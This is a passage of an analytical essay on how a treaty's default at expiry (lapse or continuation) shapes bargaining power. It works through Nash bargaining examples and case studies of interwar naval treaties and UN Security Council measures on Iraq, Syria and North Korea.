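Suppose a treaty is worth *T* in total, and without it states *i* and *j* would get *d_i* and *d_j*. The treaty adds *T* − *d_i* − *d_j*, so state *i* receives

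*d_i* + (*T* − *d_i* − *d_j*)/2 = (*T* + *d_i* − *d_j*)/2.

Nash's definition gives the same formula. His solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If state *i* receives *x*, the product is (*x* − *d_i*)(*T* − *x* − *d_j*), which is largest when the two gains are equal.

Suppose a treaty between two states, X and Y, is worth 100 in saved military spending and reduced risk of war. Under the existing terms, each state gets 50. If the treaty ended, X would get 45 and Y would get 15, perhaps because X could build weapons faster. Both states therefore prefer the existing terms to no treaty.

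| Default | What X and Y get if talks fail | What agreement adds | What X and Y get after bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 45 and 15 | 40 | 65 and 35 |
| Continuation | 50 and 50 | 0 | 50 and 50 |

Under a lapse default, the two no-treaty payoffs add up to 60, so renewal is worth 40 more than failure. The states split that gain equally, which brings X to 65 and Y to 35. Under a continuation default, failure to agree leaves each state with 50, and there is nothing to gain from a new agreement. Switching from a continuation default to a lapse default therefore moves 15 points from Y to X, although the treaty survives and both states have a veto in either case.

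X can demand more under the lapse default because it would lose less if the talks failed. Compared with the existing 50–50 division, X would lose 5 points if the treaty lapsed, and Y would lose 35. Compared with a 65–35 division, each would lose 20, so neither has more reason than the other to give way.

Only the difference between the no-treaty payoffs affects the division. If both payoffs were ten points higher, at 55 and 25, the result would still be 65 and 35. If both were 30, a lapse default would produce 50 and 50, just like continuation. An expiry date therefore threatens the existing terms when one state would cope with the treaty's end much better than the other and the terms do not already reflect that, not merely because it allows either state to end the treaty.

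The Nash solution lies halfway between the two possible final offers. If X could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer under the lapse default, it would take 85 and leave Y with 15. If Y could make one, it would take 55 and leave X with 45. The midpoint for X, between 85 and 45, is 65. A state can therefore do far better than the Nash solution if it makes the last offer before the deadline, and far worse if it has to respond to one.

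Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, gave a reason to expect ordinary talks to end near the midpoint. They modelled two bargainers who take turns making offers and want to settle either because they are impatient or because the talks might break down. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution. An expiry date can weaken this result because it creates a last moment for offers.

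### What the numbers assume

The formula assumes that the parties can shift a treaty's benefits between them without loss, as they can with money. States can do this to some extent by adjusting limits, paying for inspections or making concessions on another subject. But many concessions hurt the state that makes them more than they help the state that receives them.

Suppose X gains only half a point for every point that Y gives up. The product of their gains is then largest when Y gives up 12.5 points and X receives 6.25. X ends with 56.25 and Y with 37.5, so more than six points of the treaty's value are lost. X still benefits from the lapse default, but it gains about six points instead of 15.

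If the states cannot shift any benefits, X must choose between renewing the treaty as it stands, which gives it 50, and letting it end, which gives it 45. X therefore renews and has no leverage. A clause that allowed the parties only to approve or reject the existing text would bring them closer to this situation, but X could still ask for a concession outside the treaty in return for its signature.

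If benefits do move freely and both states know all the payoffs, the default has no effect on whether the treaty survives. Suppose X's no-treaty payoff rose to 70 and Y's to 40, so that the two states together would be better off without the treaty. Under a lapse default, they would let it expire and get 70 and 40. Under a continuation default that required both to agree on termination, X would offer Y 15 points for its consent, and each would end with 55. The treaty ends either way, and the default determines whether X has to compensate Y. In practice, a default can preserve a treaty that should end, or end one that should continue, because governments find concessions difficult to make and have to guess each other's payoffs.

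The states must also believe each other's threats. Under the lapse default, X does not have to act to carry out its threat, because the treaty ends by itself if the talks fail. Under the continuation default, X might still announce that it would rather have no treaty, but it would then get 45 instead of 50, so Y has no reason to believe the announcement.

This is why the existing 50–50 terms hold under continuation even though X's no-treaty payoff is still three times Y's. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticised economists for automatically using a bargainer's best alternative as the starting point in Nash's formula. In their analysis, an alternative affects the deal only if the bargainer would actually leave and take it, and this prediction did well in their experiment. If X's no-treaty payoff were above 50 and it could withdraw alone, its threat to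 leave would be credible under continuation too.

Even under a lapse default, X may have trouble convincing Y that an offer is final. If X demands 85 and Y answers with 60 an hour before the deadline, X would rather sign than receive 45. Oregon officials faced a similar problem because they could hold several votes in a year. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, predicted that a setter with several chances would start with a high request and lower it after each defeat.

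In the 1971 data, officials hardly gave way. Ladha and his co-authors found that 42 districts lost their first vote after proposing an average of $985 per student, and that their next proposals averaged $973. Sixteen of the 42 resubmitted the same budget, and three asked for slightly more. All 42 districts eventually passed a budget. The vote totals suggest that turnout rose and some opponents changed their minds as school closure came closer. Refusing to compromise can therefore work even when everyone knows another offer is possible, provided the other side fears the deadline more.

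### How a treaty can end although every party wants it

So far, X and Y have known each other's no-treaty payoffs. Real governments don't, because these payoffs depend on secret weapons programmes, the state of the economy and how much risk the leadership will accept. Each side also has reasons to exaggerate how well it would do without the treaty.

Suppose Y's no-treaty payoff is either 15 or 45. Y knows which, but X considers the two equally likely. X's own no-treaty payoff is still 45, and X makes the last offer before the treaty lapses. X could ask for 55 and leave Y with 45, which Y would accept in either case. Or X could ask for 85 and leave Y with 15, which Y would accept only if its no-treaty payoff is 15.

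The modest demand gives X a certain 55. The greedy demand gives it an even chance of 85 or 45, for an average of 65, so X makes the greedy demand. If Y's no-treaty payoff turns out to be 45, Y refuses and the treaty lapses. Both states then have 45, although each would have had 50 under the existing terms. X's choice was still reasonable given what it knew, because the greedy demand has the higher average whenever X thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that Y is in the weak position.

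Y cannot solve this by telling X the truth. If X believed Y's claim to have a no-treaty payoff of 45, a weak Y would make the same claim and receive 45 instead of 15. X therefore discounts the claim even when it is true. Y could try to prove its strength, perhaps by showing X its weapons plants, but that might reveal what it most wants to hide. Otherwise, Y can convince X only by refusing the offer and letting the deadline approach. A weak Y that is bluffing will do the same for as long as it dares. If X does not improve its offer and the bluffing Y does not give in before the deadline, the treaty ends because of the bluff.

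Under a continuation default with no unilateral exit, the same greedy demand does much less harm, because when Y refuses it, the existing terms stay in force and each state keeps its 50. X's ignorance can still prevent the two from agreeing on better terms.

School elections show how often proposers misjudge what the other side will accept. With full information, officials would know the largest budget that could pass, and no budget would fail. In New York, 142 of the 544 districts that Romer and colleagues studied lost their first vote. In Oregon, 17 of the 111 districts needed at least three votes, and failed votes closed schools in some districts for several months. Voters there were often rejecting one budget and waiting for another, so a first defeat was less serious than the loss of a treaty would be. But schools closed even though officials and most voters presumably wanted them open.

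Sometimes the proposer knows more than the responder about what will happen after a refusal. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) extended the setter model to this case and concluded that the offer can reveal something about the reversion point. If X alone knows how quickly it could build weapons after a lapse, Y may infer from a generous offer that X is less prepared than it claims. X then has a reason to demand more than it would if its position were known, to avoid looking weak.

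The responder may also be unable to judge the offer. A revised arms treaty can contain hundreds of pages on counting rules and inspections, and the government that drafted it may understand their effects better than the one that has to approve it. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga 2026) models a proposer who privately sees several workable policies and chooses one to put forward. The responder can evaluate the proposal with some probability, and otherwise has to decide whether to trust the proposer.

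In the main example, there are eight policies, and the responder can evaluate the proposal one time in four. A policy picked at random would benefit both sides about 86 per cent of the time. If the responder always accepted proposals she couldn't evaluate, the proposer would have an incentive to pick policies that benefit only himself. If she always refused them, he would offer only policies she would accept after evaluating them, and she would be wrong to refuse the rest. In equilibrium, she accepts about 17 per cent of the proposals she can't evaluate, which is just low enough to keep him mostly honest. He offers a policy that benefits both sides 84 per cent of the time, but she accepts only 34 per cent of all proposals.

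Ali, Mihm and Siga cite the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. President Woodrow Wilson had negotiated the treaty without consulting the Senate, and critics suspected that its commitment to mutual defence was a way to take power from Congress. The case illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it, since senators also objected to the treaty's substance.

The proposer also loses from this distrust. In the example, his expected payoff is 0.58 and the responder's is 0.10, but if he could commit to offering only mutually beneficial policies, they would get 1.47 and 0.53. Even if the policy were chosen at random, he would do better, getting 0.90 while the responder got 1.03. Both sides can also gain if the responder is able to evaluate proposals more often, because more proposals then pass. For a treaty, this favours drafting the renewal text jointly and giving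 each government's experts time to examine it well before the deadline.

In this model, rejecting a revision leaves both sides where they started. When a treaty is about to expire, however, rejection leaves them with no treaty, so a government that distrusts the revised text has to decide whether its suspicions justify that risk. If the treaty continues by default, the government can reject the revision and keep the old terms, including any that no longer suit either side.

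## Does the default matter if states can withdraw anyway?

Many treaties that continue by default also let any party leave on notice. Between two states, this seems to make the choice of default unimportant, because under either default the treaty survives only if both want it. Suppose X and Y have a missile treaty that stays in force unless one of them gives six months' notice. If X wants the treaty to end, it gives notice, and the limits end for both states. If the treaty instead lapsed by default, X could end it by refusing to renew.

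The objection applies to many treaties. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019) reports that the vast majority let a state withdraw after giving notice and waiting a set period, although such clauses are less common in security agreements. If either party to a two-party treaty can withdraw, a single supporter can no longer keep the treaty alive by vetoing its end, so the choice of default would affect only the paperwork.

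The objection that states can withdraw anyway is right about one thing: a two-party treaty that continues by default cannot hold an unwilling state if it has an exit clause. But the objection assumes that a state threatening to leave would actually do so, and that neither leaving nor renewing has any drawbacks. It is also weaker for treaties with many parties, since a state that withdraws usually releases only itself.

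### When a threat to leave is credible

In the running example, X and Y each get 50 under the existing terms. Without a treaty, X would get 45 and Y would get 15. X can hold out for 65 under a lapse default, but under a continuation default its threat to end the treaty fails because X would lose five points by carrying it out. A right to withdraw on six months' notice does not change this.

X might try to create a deadline by giving notice. The treaty would then be due to end in six months, much as it would under a lapse default. But the Vienna Convention lets X revoke its notice without Y's consent before the notice takes effect. Y can therefore wait until the last day and expect X to revoke it rather than drop from 50 to 45.

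If the treaty made withdrawal notices irrevocable, X would need Y's agreement to save the treaty after giving notice, and the two states would bargain from 45 and 15, as they would under a lapse default. Irrevocability would give X a credible threat, even though it may seem to discourage exit. Drafters who want to protect the existing terms should let states revoke their notices.

The threat also becomes credible if X would be better off outside the treaty. Suppose X's no-treaty payoff rises to 55. Y would still fall to 15 if the treaty ended, so it has good reason to offer X more. Under the theory of outside options that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested, Y only has to match the 55 X could get by leaving. Under a lapse default, X would get 70. The table shows how this difference changes as X's no-treaty payoff rises while Y's stays at 15.

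| X's no-treaty payoff | What X gets under a lapse default | What X gets under a continuation default with exit on notice |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 65 | 50 |
| 55 | 70 | 55 |
| 75 | 80 | 75 |
| 85 | 85 | 85 |

In the last row, the two no-treaty payoffs add up to 100, the treaty's full value, so the states have nothing left to bargain over and the defaults are equivalent. As long as the treaty is worth more to the two states together than no treaty, X does better under a lapse default, even though it can withdraw under either default.

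### When acting has a cost

Apart from its effect on leverage, the default can decide whether a treaty survives, because governments have to act to avoid the default outcome. Let *g* be what a state gains from having the treaty rather than no treaty, which is negative if the treaty makes the state worse off. Let *r* be the burden on the state of renewing the treaty and *e* the burden of leaving it.

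Under a lapse default, the state renews only if *g* is greater than *r*. Under a continuation default, it leaves only if its loss, −*g*, is greater than *e*. When *g* lies between −*e* and *r*, the state does nothing under either rule, so the default determines whether it stays in the treaty.

Suppose the treaty leaves a state 5 points worse off, so *g* = −5. The state would lose 8 points by withdrawing, and renewing itself would lose it 3. Under a continuation default, the state stays, because it would lose 8 points by withdrawing and only 5 by staying. Under a lapse default, it lets the treaty end. The table gives the results for other values of *g*, assuming that the other party wants the treaty to continue.

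| The state's gain, *g* | Lapse default | Continuation default |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | It does not renew, and the treaty ends | It leaves, and the treaty ends |
| −5 | It does not renew, and the treaty ends | It stays, and the treaty continues |
| 2 | It does not renew, and the treaty ends | It stays, and the treaty continues |
| 6 | It renews, and the treaty continues | It stays, and the treaty continues |

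With these costs, the default determines the outcome whenever *g* is between −8 and 3. That range is 11 points wide, the sum of the two costs. If both costs were zero, the range would disappear, and the objection would be correct about whether the treaty survives.

If the treaty's value to the state is −5, a continuation default keeps the state in a treaty that harms it, and if the value is 2, a lapse default ends a beneficial treaty because renewal is too much trouble. The other party could prevent the lapse by making renewal easier or offering something in return, if it knew about the problem in time.

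The model so far assigns no penalty to refusing to renew, but there may be one. If Y publicly proposes an extension and X turns it down, other governments may blame X much as they would if it had withdrawn. Suppose X loses 4 points by refusing. X now compares *g* − 3 with −4, so it renews whenever *g* is above −1. The range in which the default determines the outcome narrows from 11 points to 7. If X lost 8 points by refusing, as it does by withdrawing, the range would be only 3 points wide, equal to what X loses by renewing. The default therefore matters most when a government can let a treaty expire without attracting much attention.

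A continuation default does not always make a treaty last longer. Suppose a government usually values a treaty at 6, but values it at -10 for a year after a crisis. If the treaty continues by default but allows withdrawal at any time, the government may leave that year. A ten-year treaty with no exit clause would survive the crisis unless it was due for renewal that year. Many fixed-term arms treaties also have an exit clause, so a government can leave during any crisis, and the treaty must still be renewed when its term ends.

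### What leaving costs

Formally leaving a treaty is easy, since a short letter is usually enough. A few treaties also require the state to give reasons. Helfer notes that this requirement is easy to meet, so having to explain may embarrass a government but seldom stops it from leaving.

Notice periods are more of a burden because they give the other parties time to plan and opponents at home time to organise. Some governments have refused to wait. The United States, for example, announced its withdrawal from a protocol on consular disputes with apparently immediate effect. But as Helfer observes in his earlier work, the Vienna Convention requires a year's notice to leave a treaty that has no exit clause.

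How hard opponents of withdrawal fight may depend on how the treaty was adopted. Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues that treaties adopted after a bitter domestic struggle last longer because the groups that won will defend the result. Trade agreements often passed legislatures by narrow margins, and they lasted. Investment treaties passed with hardly any opposition, and several governments later abandoned or renegotiated them after losing cases brought under them.

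Nzelibe also attributes the difference to the retaliation that a state can expect from its partners if it leaves a trade agreement. In the model above, retaliation would lower the state's no-treaty payoff rather than raise its cost of leaving, because partners could also raise their tariffs after a lapse. Only the domestic fight over sending a notice is specific to a continuation default.

### Who decides at home

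Helfer reports that 43 of 190 written constitutions have rules on leaving treaties, and 39 of those require the legislature to approve at least some exits. In most other countries it is unclear who has the power to withdraw, though in practice the executive has usually acted alone. These constitutional rules have little effect under international law. If a president or foreign minister sends a valid notice in breach of the constitution and nobody reverses it in time, the state still leaves the treaty.

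In South Africa, the notice period gave domestic opponents that time. The government gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. In February 2017, eight months before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the country's High Court ruled the notice unconstitutional, and the government revoked it. If South Africa's membership had been due to expire, the government might have ended it by doing nothing, and opponents would have had no notice to challenge.

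In the United States, leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. Nzelibe cites the legal scholar Curtis Bradley, who found that nineteenth-century officials assumed a president needed authority from Congress to withdraw, while officials now assume the president can act alone. President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without authority from Congress. He gave a year's notice in December 1978, and members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case before the treaty ended, without deciding whether he had the power to end it.

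Making a treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. In *Treaties' End*, Hathaway gives the example of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which a small but determined opposition had held up since 1994. A congressional-executive agreement is easier because it needs only a majority in each house. Presidents use this route for most trade agreements, but using it for a major arms treaty would be controversial.

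Whether an extension needs a new Senate vote depends on the treaty's original text. The New START text that the Senate approved in 2010 allowed the parties to extend the treaty by up to five years, so President Joe Biden could agree to a five-year extension in 2021 without another vote. An extension that the text did not provide for would normally be an amendment, which requires the same two-thirds vote as a new treaty.

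If every senator votes, 34 can block such an amendment. Under a lapse default, those 34 could end a treaty that the president and the other 66 wanted to keep. Under a continuation default, they could not, but the president could withdraw even if all 100 senators objected. The default thus affects who in Washington can end the treaty, as well as which state can.

Russian law treats extension and withdrawal more evenly. The 2021 New START extension needed a federal law, and Russia's 1995 law on international treaties also requires a federal law to leave a treaty that parliament ratified. This requirement need not be much of an obstacle when the president wants something done. Both houses approved the extension on the same day, 27 January 2021. Helfer expects leaders of authoritarian states to make these decisions themselves, whatever their constitutions require.

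An American president who wants to keep a treaty may therefore prefer a continuation default, or a lapse default with extensions written into the text in advance. A Russian president has less reason to care which of these the treaty uses, at least where his own parliament is concerned.

### Do states stick with the default?

Some of the best evidence that defaults affect states comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction. Some treaties let states opt in to the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty, while others apply it by default but let states opt out. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith compared how states responded to the two kinds of clause.

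Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* reports that 80 per cent of states kept the Court's jurisdiction under opt-out clauses, while only a small percentage accepted it under opt-in clauses. The UN climate convention has an opt-in clause, and only the Netherlands, of more than 190 parties, had used it. Galbraith's *Treaty Options* (2013) concludes that the framing of such choices "matters powerfully" and that rational choice theory does not explain why.

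The effort of opting in or out can't explain much of this gap. A state can often do either when it joins the treaty, while its lawyers are already preparing documents, so the choice adds perhaps a sentence. Galbraith also found that in human rights treaties, states joined optional protocols at much higher rates than they used opt-in clauses in the main text, even though joining a protocol means ratifying a separate treaty, which is more work than making a declaration.

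Her results fit research on individuals, who tend to favour the option they see as the status quo. A government may also find it more awkward to reject a court publicly than never to have accepted it. In the model, that awkwardness would count as a drawback of leaving, so the results don't necessarily show that governments are irrational.

The comparison is limited evidence about treaty extension. Nobody assigned the clauses at random, and drafters may have chosen opt-in clauses because they expected resistance to the Court. Hyvarinen reports that the pattern remains after allowing for other factors, but further differences between the treaties could still contribute to it. Broude (2015), in *International Law as Behavior Symposium*, asks whether negotiators know about such biases and take them into account. If they do, drafters may choose a default because they expect states to keep it,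 which makes the default's own effect harder to measure.

States also usually have less at stake in the Court's jurisdiction than in an arms treaty. Most will never face a case under a particular treaty, so the Court's jurisdiction has almost no value to them, and a small burden or a mild bias can decide whether they accept it. A missile limit affects military budgets every year. Rival states are more likely to have strong views about it, so fewer of them will be indifferent enough for the default to decide. We should therefore expect a much narrower gap when arms treaties come up for renewal.

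An end date may also help a treaty by getting a busy government's attention. *Deadlines as Behavior in Diplomacy and International Law* (Galbraith 2015) describes how a deadline did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997, and the Clinton administration used that date to press a reluctant Senate for its consent. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright listed four things the United States would lose by missing the date, including a seat on the treaty's executive council and a role in inspections.

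Galbraith finds that Albright exaggerated. Only the council seat depended on joining promptly, and even for that the real deadline was probably about a week later. The date was still critical in moving the Senate to act. Supporters of a treaty that is about to expire could make a similar but better argument, because they would not need to exaggerate the deadline.

Deadlines can also make talks harder. In laboratory experiments, people with a deadline negotiate more closed-mindedly and are more influenced by whether a choice looks like a gain or a loss. Galbraith thinks many of these findings have "at least modest relevance" to international affairs, but she stresses that there is considerable uncertainty about applying them to states.

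### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

Two naval treaties between the world wars had different defaults but ended on the same day. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited capital ships, the largest warships of the time, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Its default was continuation. Under Article XXIII, it would last until at least 31 December 1936 and then continue until two years after any party gave notice, when it would end for all five (*Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924).

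Most terms of the London treaty of 1930 would lapse by default. Its main new limits, on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, bound the United States, Britain and Japan. Under Article 23, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, these limits expired on 31 December 1936. The article set no time limit on the rules for submarine attacks against merchant ships, and it kept some provisions on aircraft carriers in force for as long as the Washington treaty. The parties also had to meet in 1935 to draft a replacement.

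By 1934 Japan wanted to get rid of the ratios that gave it a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. It only had to refuse a new agreement to end the London limits, but to end the Washington limits on the same date, it had to give notice by 31 December 1934. The Privy Council, which advised the emperor, passed a resolution on the notice on 19 December, according to an archive entry for JACAR's *Resolution of Privy Council* (1934). Ten days later Ambassador Hirosi Saito delivered the notice in Washington.

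He gave notice two days before the deadline, but missing it would have made little difference to Japan, because a notice given a month late would have kept the treaty in force for only about a month longer. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, a state that missed the deadline could be bound for another five years.

*Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reprints the notice, a single sentence that gave no reasons. Japan nevertheless took trouble to explain itself. Secretary of State Cordell Hull told his ambassador in London by telegram (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Bingham)*) that Saito had handed him three other papers, two of them advance copies of press statements. Hull added that Tokyo had planned "with careful forethought" for a spokesman, not the foreign minister, to issue one of the statements. In the remaining paper, *The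 Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito objected to the ratios and called it "inadmissible" for the treaty to continue.

These efforts did not spare Japan criticism. *The Times* of London, quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, wrote that Japanese diplomacy had made the notice look like a formality but could not conceal the "demolition" of a model agreement. Hull was milder in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (Hull, 1934), expressing "genuine regret" but accepting that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty". The treaty did not need renewing, so he was describing withdrawal from a treaty that continued by default as if it were a refusal to renew one that lapsed by default.

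The outcome supports his framing. Japan objected to the ratios strongly enough to give notice, so both sets of limits ended on 31 December 1936. In the model's terms, Japan's loss from the treaty was greater than its cost of leaving, so the default could not keep the agreement in force.

The Washington clause did make Japan declare its intentions two years in advance. In his statement (copy on ibiblio), Hull pointed out that the treaty remained in force until the end of 1936 and offered to use the time for negotiations. The powers met in London in December 1935, but Japan left the conference the following month without an agreement. In 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty without Japan that was to last until the end of 1942.

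If the Japanese government had objected less strongly to the ratios, it might have let the December 1934 deadline pass. The capital-ship limits would then have continued into 1937, but the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines would still have expired unless Japan agreed to replace them.

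## What happened when the Security Council used both defaults?

Japan could end both naval treaties in 1936 because the one without an expiry date allowed it to withdraw. States have no such exit from binding decisions of the UN Security Council, so the Council is useful for comparing the two defaults. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms, and five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. An abstention does not count as a veto. The same rule applies when the Council adopts, renews or ends a measure, so the same five states hold the veto each time. Some measures continue until the Council ends them, while others expire on a set date.

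These measures are resolutions, not treaties. A binding resolution applies to every UN member, including the state it targets, which often has no seat on the Council. No government can withdraw from it unilaterally by giving notice.

Permanent members can veto a decision, but any seven members can also block one by withholding their votes, since that leaves only eight in favour.

### Iraq: sanctions with no end date

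The Council adopted Resolution 661 on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It banned almost all trade with Iraq and had no end date. In April 1991, after a coalition led by the United States had driven Iraqi forces out, Resolution 687 set conditions for lifting the ban. Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction, accept Kuwait's borders and return Kuwaiti property and missing persons. MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (1995) compares these conditions to the terms of a peace treaty.

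Iraq could not end the sanctions just by meeting these conditions, because the Council had to agree that Iraq had met them. Members also disagreed about what the conditions were. Resolution 687 mentioned compliance with "all other relevant resolutions", which some members took to include Resolution 688, on Iraq's treatment of its population. According to MERIP, Resolution 688 had no precise criteria for compliance. A government that wanted to keep the sanctions could therefore always argue that Iraq had not done enough.

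In *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993), the legal scholar David Caron called a permanent member's power to keep such a measure in force a "reverse veto". He also concluded that resolutions do not expire by themselves when circumstances change. They end only if their text provides for it or the Council votes to end them.

In *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), Galbraith writes that the American reverse veto prevented any easing of the Iraq sanctions. The United States did not have to cast a veto, since the other members knew it would block any draft that lifted them. Most of the sanctions lasted almost thirteen years, until Resolution 1483 ended them on 22 May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the Iraqi government.

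The same power protected the Council's other resolutions on Iraq from repeal. One of these, Resolution 678, authorised states to use "all necessary means" against Iraq in the first Gulf War. The United States later cited it, together with other resolutions from the period, as a legal basis for the 2003 invasion.

Caron suggested that the Council write a different voting rule for termination into its resolutions, so that a large enough majority could end a measure even if a permanent member objected. The Council instead began to set expiry dates. In May 2000 it imposed an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea for twelve months, then let it lapse. Resolution 1343 of March 2001 limited certain sanctions against Liberia to one year and made any extension depend on whether Liberia had complied. Galbraith notes that it is unclear whether anyone could enforce such a standard. A permanent member that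 wanted the sanctions to end could veto their renewal even if Liberia had not complied.

Oette (2002), in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, called the change "the end of unlimited sanctions", but the Council later imposed sanctions without an expiry date on North Korea and Iran.

### Syria: aid that needed repeated renewal

During Syria's civil war, the Council allowed the UN to bring aid across the border, without the government's consent, into areas the government did not control. Many members did not trust the government to distribute aid fairly there. China and Russia, the government's ally, saw the arrangement as an exceptional breach of Syrian sovereignty and wanted to replace it with deliveries through government territory.

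The authorisation always had an expiry date. The table gives the terms of each resolution, with votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | Date adopted | Vote | Crossings | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2165 | 14 July 2014 | 15–0–0 | 4 | 180 days |
| 2191 | 17 December 2014 | 15–0–0 | 4 | 12 months |
| 2258 | 22 December 2015 | 15–0–0 | 4 | 12 months |
| 2332 | 21 December 2016 | 15–0–0 | 4 | 12 months |
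| 2393 | 19 December 2017 | 12–0–3 | 4 | 12 months |
| 2449 | 13 December 2018 | 13–0–2 | 4 | 12 months |
| 2504 | 10 January 2020 | 11–0–4 | 2 | 6 months |
| 2533 | 11 July 2020 | 12–0–3 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2585 | 9 July 2021 | 15–0–0 | 1 | 6 months, then 6 more after a UN report |
| 2642 | 12 July 2022 | 12–0–3 | 1 | 6 months |
| 2672 | 9 January 2023 | 15–0–0 | 1 | 6 months |

Russia first used its renewal veto in December 2019, when it and China blocked a draft that would have kept three crossings. Three weeks later, on the day the mandate expired, the Council accepted two. In July 2020 Russia and China vetoed two more drafts within four days, and the Council settled for one crossing. Russia vetoed a twelve-month renewal in July 2022, and the Council adopted six months instead. In both July 2020 and July 2022, the authorisation lapsed for a day or two before the Council restored it.

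Security Council Report's *The Demise of the Syria Cross-border Aid Mechanism* (2023) observes that the Russian veto seemed to have become part of the negotiating process. After each veto, both sides produced new drafts and eventually agreed on a text. The United States, Britain and France could also have vetoed any of these texts, but would then have lost the aid route they wanted to keep. They let some of the weaker renewals pass by abstaining. This fits Underdal's law, under which the party that values an arrangement least sets its limits.

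Short mandates helped Russia by giving it more frequent chances to bargain. They also made aid harder to plan, and a six-month mandate adopted in July would expire in midwinter. France cited both of these problems with aid when it opposed a six-month mandate in 2023.

That July, Brazil and Switzerland led the drafting as penholders. They first proposed renewing the one remaining crossing, Bab al-Hawa, for twelve months, and Russia proposed six. The ten elected members supported a compromise of nine. Russia and Syria, through the United Arab Emirates, suggested six months plus another three if the Syrian government consented in writing. The penholders left this out of their draft because they expected most members to reject it.

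On 11 July, the day after the mandate expired, the nine-month draft received 13 votes, but China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's six-month draft then got too few votes to pass, even without a veto. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations* records that only China and Russia voted for it, while France, Britain and the United States voted against and the ten elected members abstained. This time Russia did not return to the talks, and the mechanism ended after nine years.

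One reason may be that Russia now had less to lose from a lapse. After an earthquake in February 2023, Syria had opened two other crossings from Turkey. Two days after the veto, it gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months. The UN's humanitarian office found some of the conditions troubling, including supervision of aid by the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent, neither of which was present in the area. But the reversion point was now aid with Syrian consent, close to what Russia had always wanted. Relations over Ukraine had also worsened, so the new crossings may not have been the deciding factor.

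Members then disagreed about how much had lapsed. Russia argued that the Council's other arrangements for humanitarian work in Syria, including regular reports from the secretary-general, had ended too. Other members thought that only the border authorisation had an expiry date and that everything else continued. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members had not settled the reversion point in advance.

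### North Korea: one veto and two defaults

The Council began its sanctions on North Korea with Resolution 1718 in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and gave them no end date. In 2009 it added a panel of experts to investigate violations and recommend new names for the sanctions list. The panel's mandate expired each year unless the Council renewed it. The same sanctions regime therefore had a continuation default for the sanctions and a lapse default for the panel.

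The Council renewed the panel's mandate unanimously for fourteen years. In March 2024 the United States proposed to extend it until 30 April 2025. Malta's representative later said that the draft already contained concessions, such as keeping the panel's midterm report confidential and linking the renewal to wider talks on sanctions. The Council postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March but did not produce a revised text in that time, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024).

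Russia wanted a larger concession, and proposed a one-year limit on the whole sanctions regime, tied to the panel's renewal. If the Council had agreed, Russia could have ended all the sanctions a year later with a single veto. Russia could already block the panel's renewal, and it was trying to use that power to gain the same power over the sanctions, which did not need renewal. South Korea's representative called the terms "completely unacceptable", and supporters of the sanctions had good reason to refuse them, because losing the panel's information about violations was less serious than risking the sanctions themselves.

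Russia vetoed the American draft. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* gives the vote as 13 in favour, with Russia against and China abstaining. Russia's delegate argued that the sanctions had lost touch with reality and complained that North Korea was the only country under open-ended sanctions with no provision for changing them. In the North Korea resolutions, the Council does say that it is prepared to modify or lift the sanctions, and China's delegate referred to this "reversal clause" at the same meeting. But any change needs a new decision, which the United States, Britain or France can veto.

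After the failed vote, members had about a month before the panel's mandate ended on 30 April. According to NK News, they kept negotiating and discussed Russia's earlier proposal again, but did not reach agreement. The sanctions committee continued its work and states still had to apply the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*.

This comparison is cleaner than the one between Iraq and Syria because the target, the Council's membership and the state that wanted change were the same in both cases. Russia could end the panel alone, but to end the sanctions it would have needed eight other votes and no veto from any other permanent member.

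However, the panel and the sanctions were not equally important, and Russia had its own reason to object to the panel. The American representative said the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations, and Britain accused Russia of wanting to be free to buy North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Losing the panel also weakened the sanctions, because such purchases became harder to prove. In October 2024, eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

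### Iran: how the deal reversed the veto

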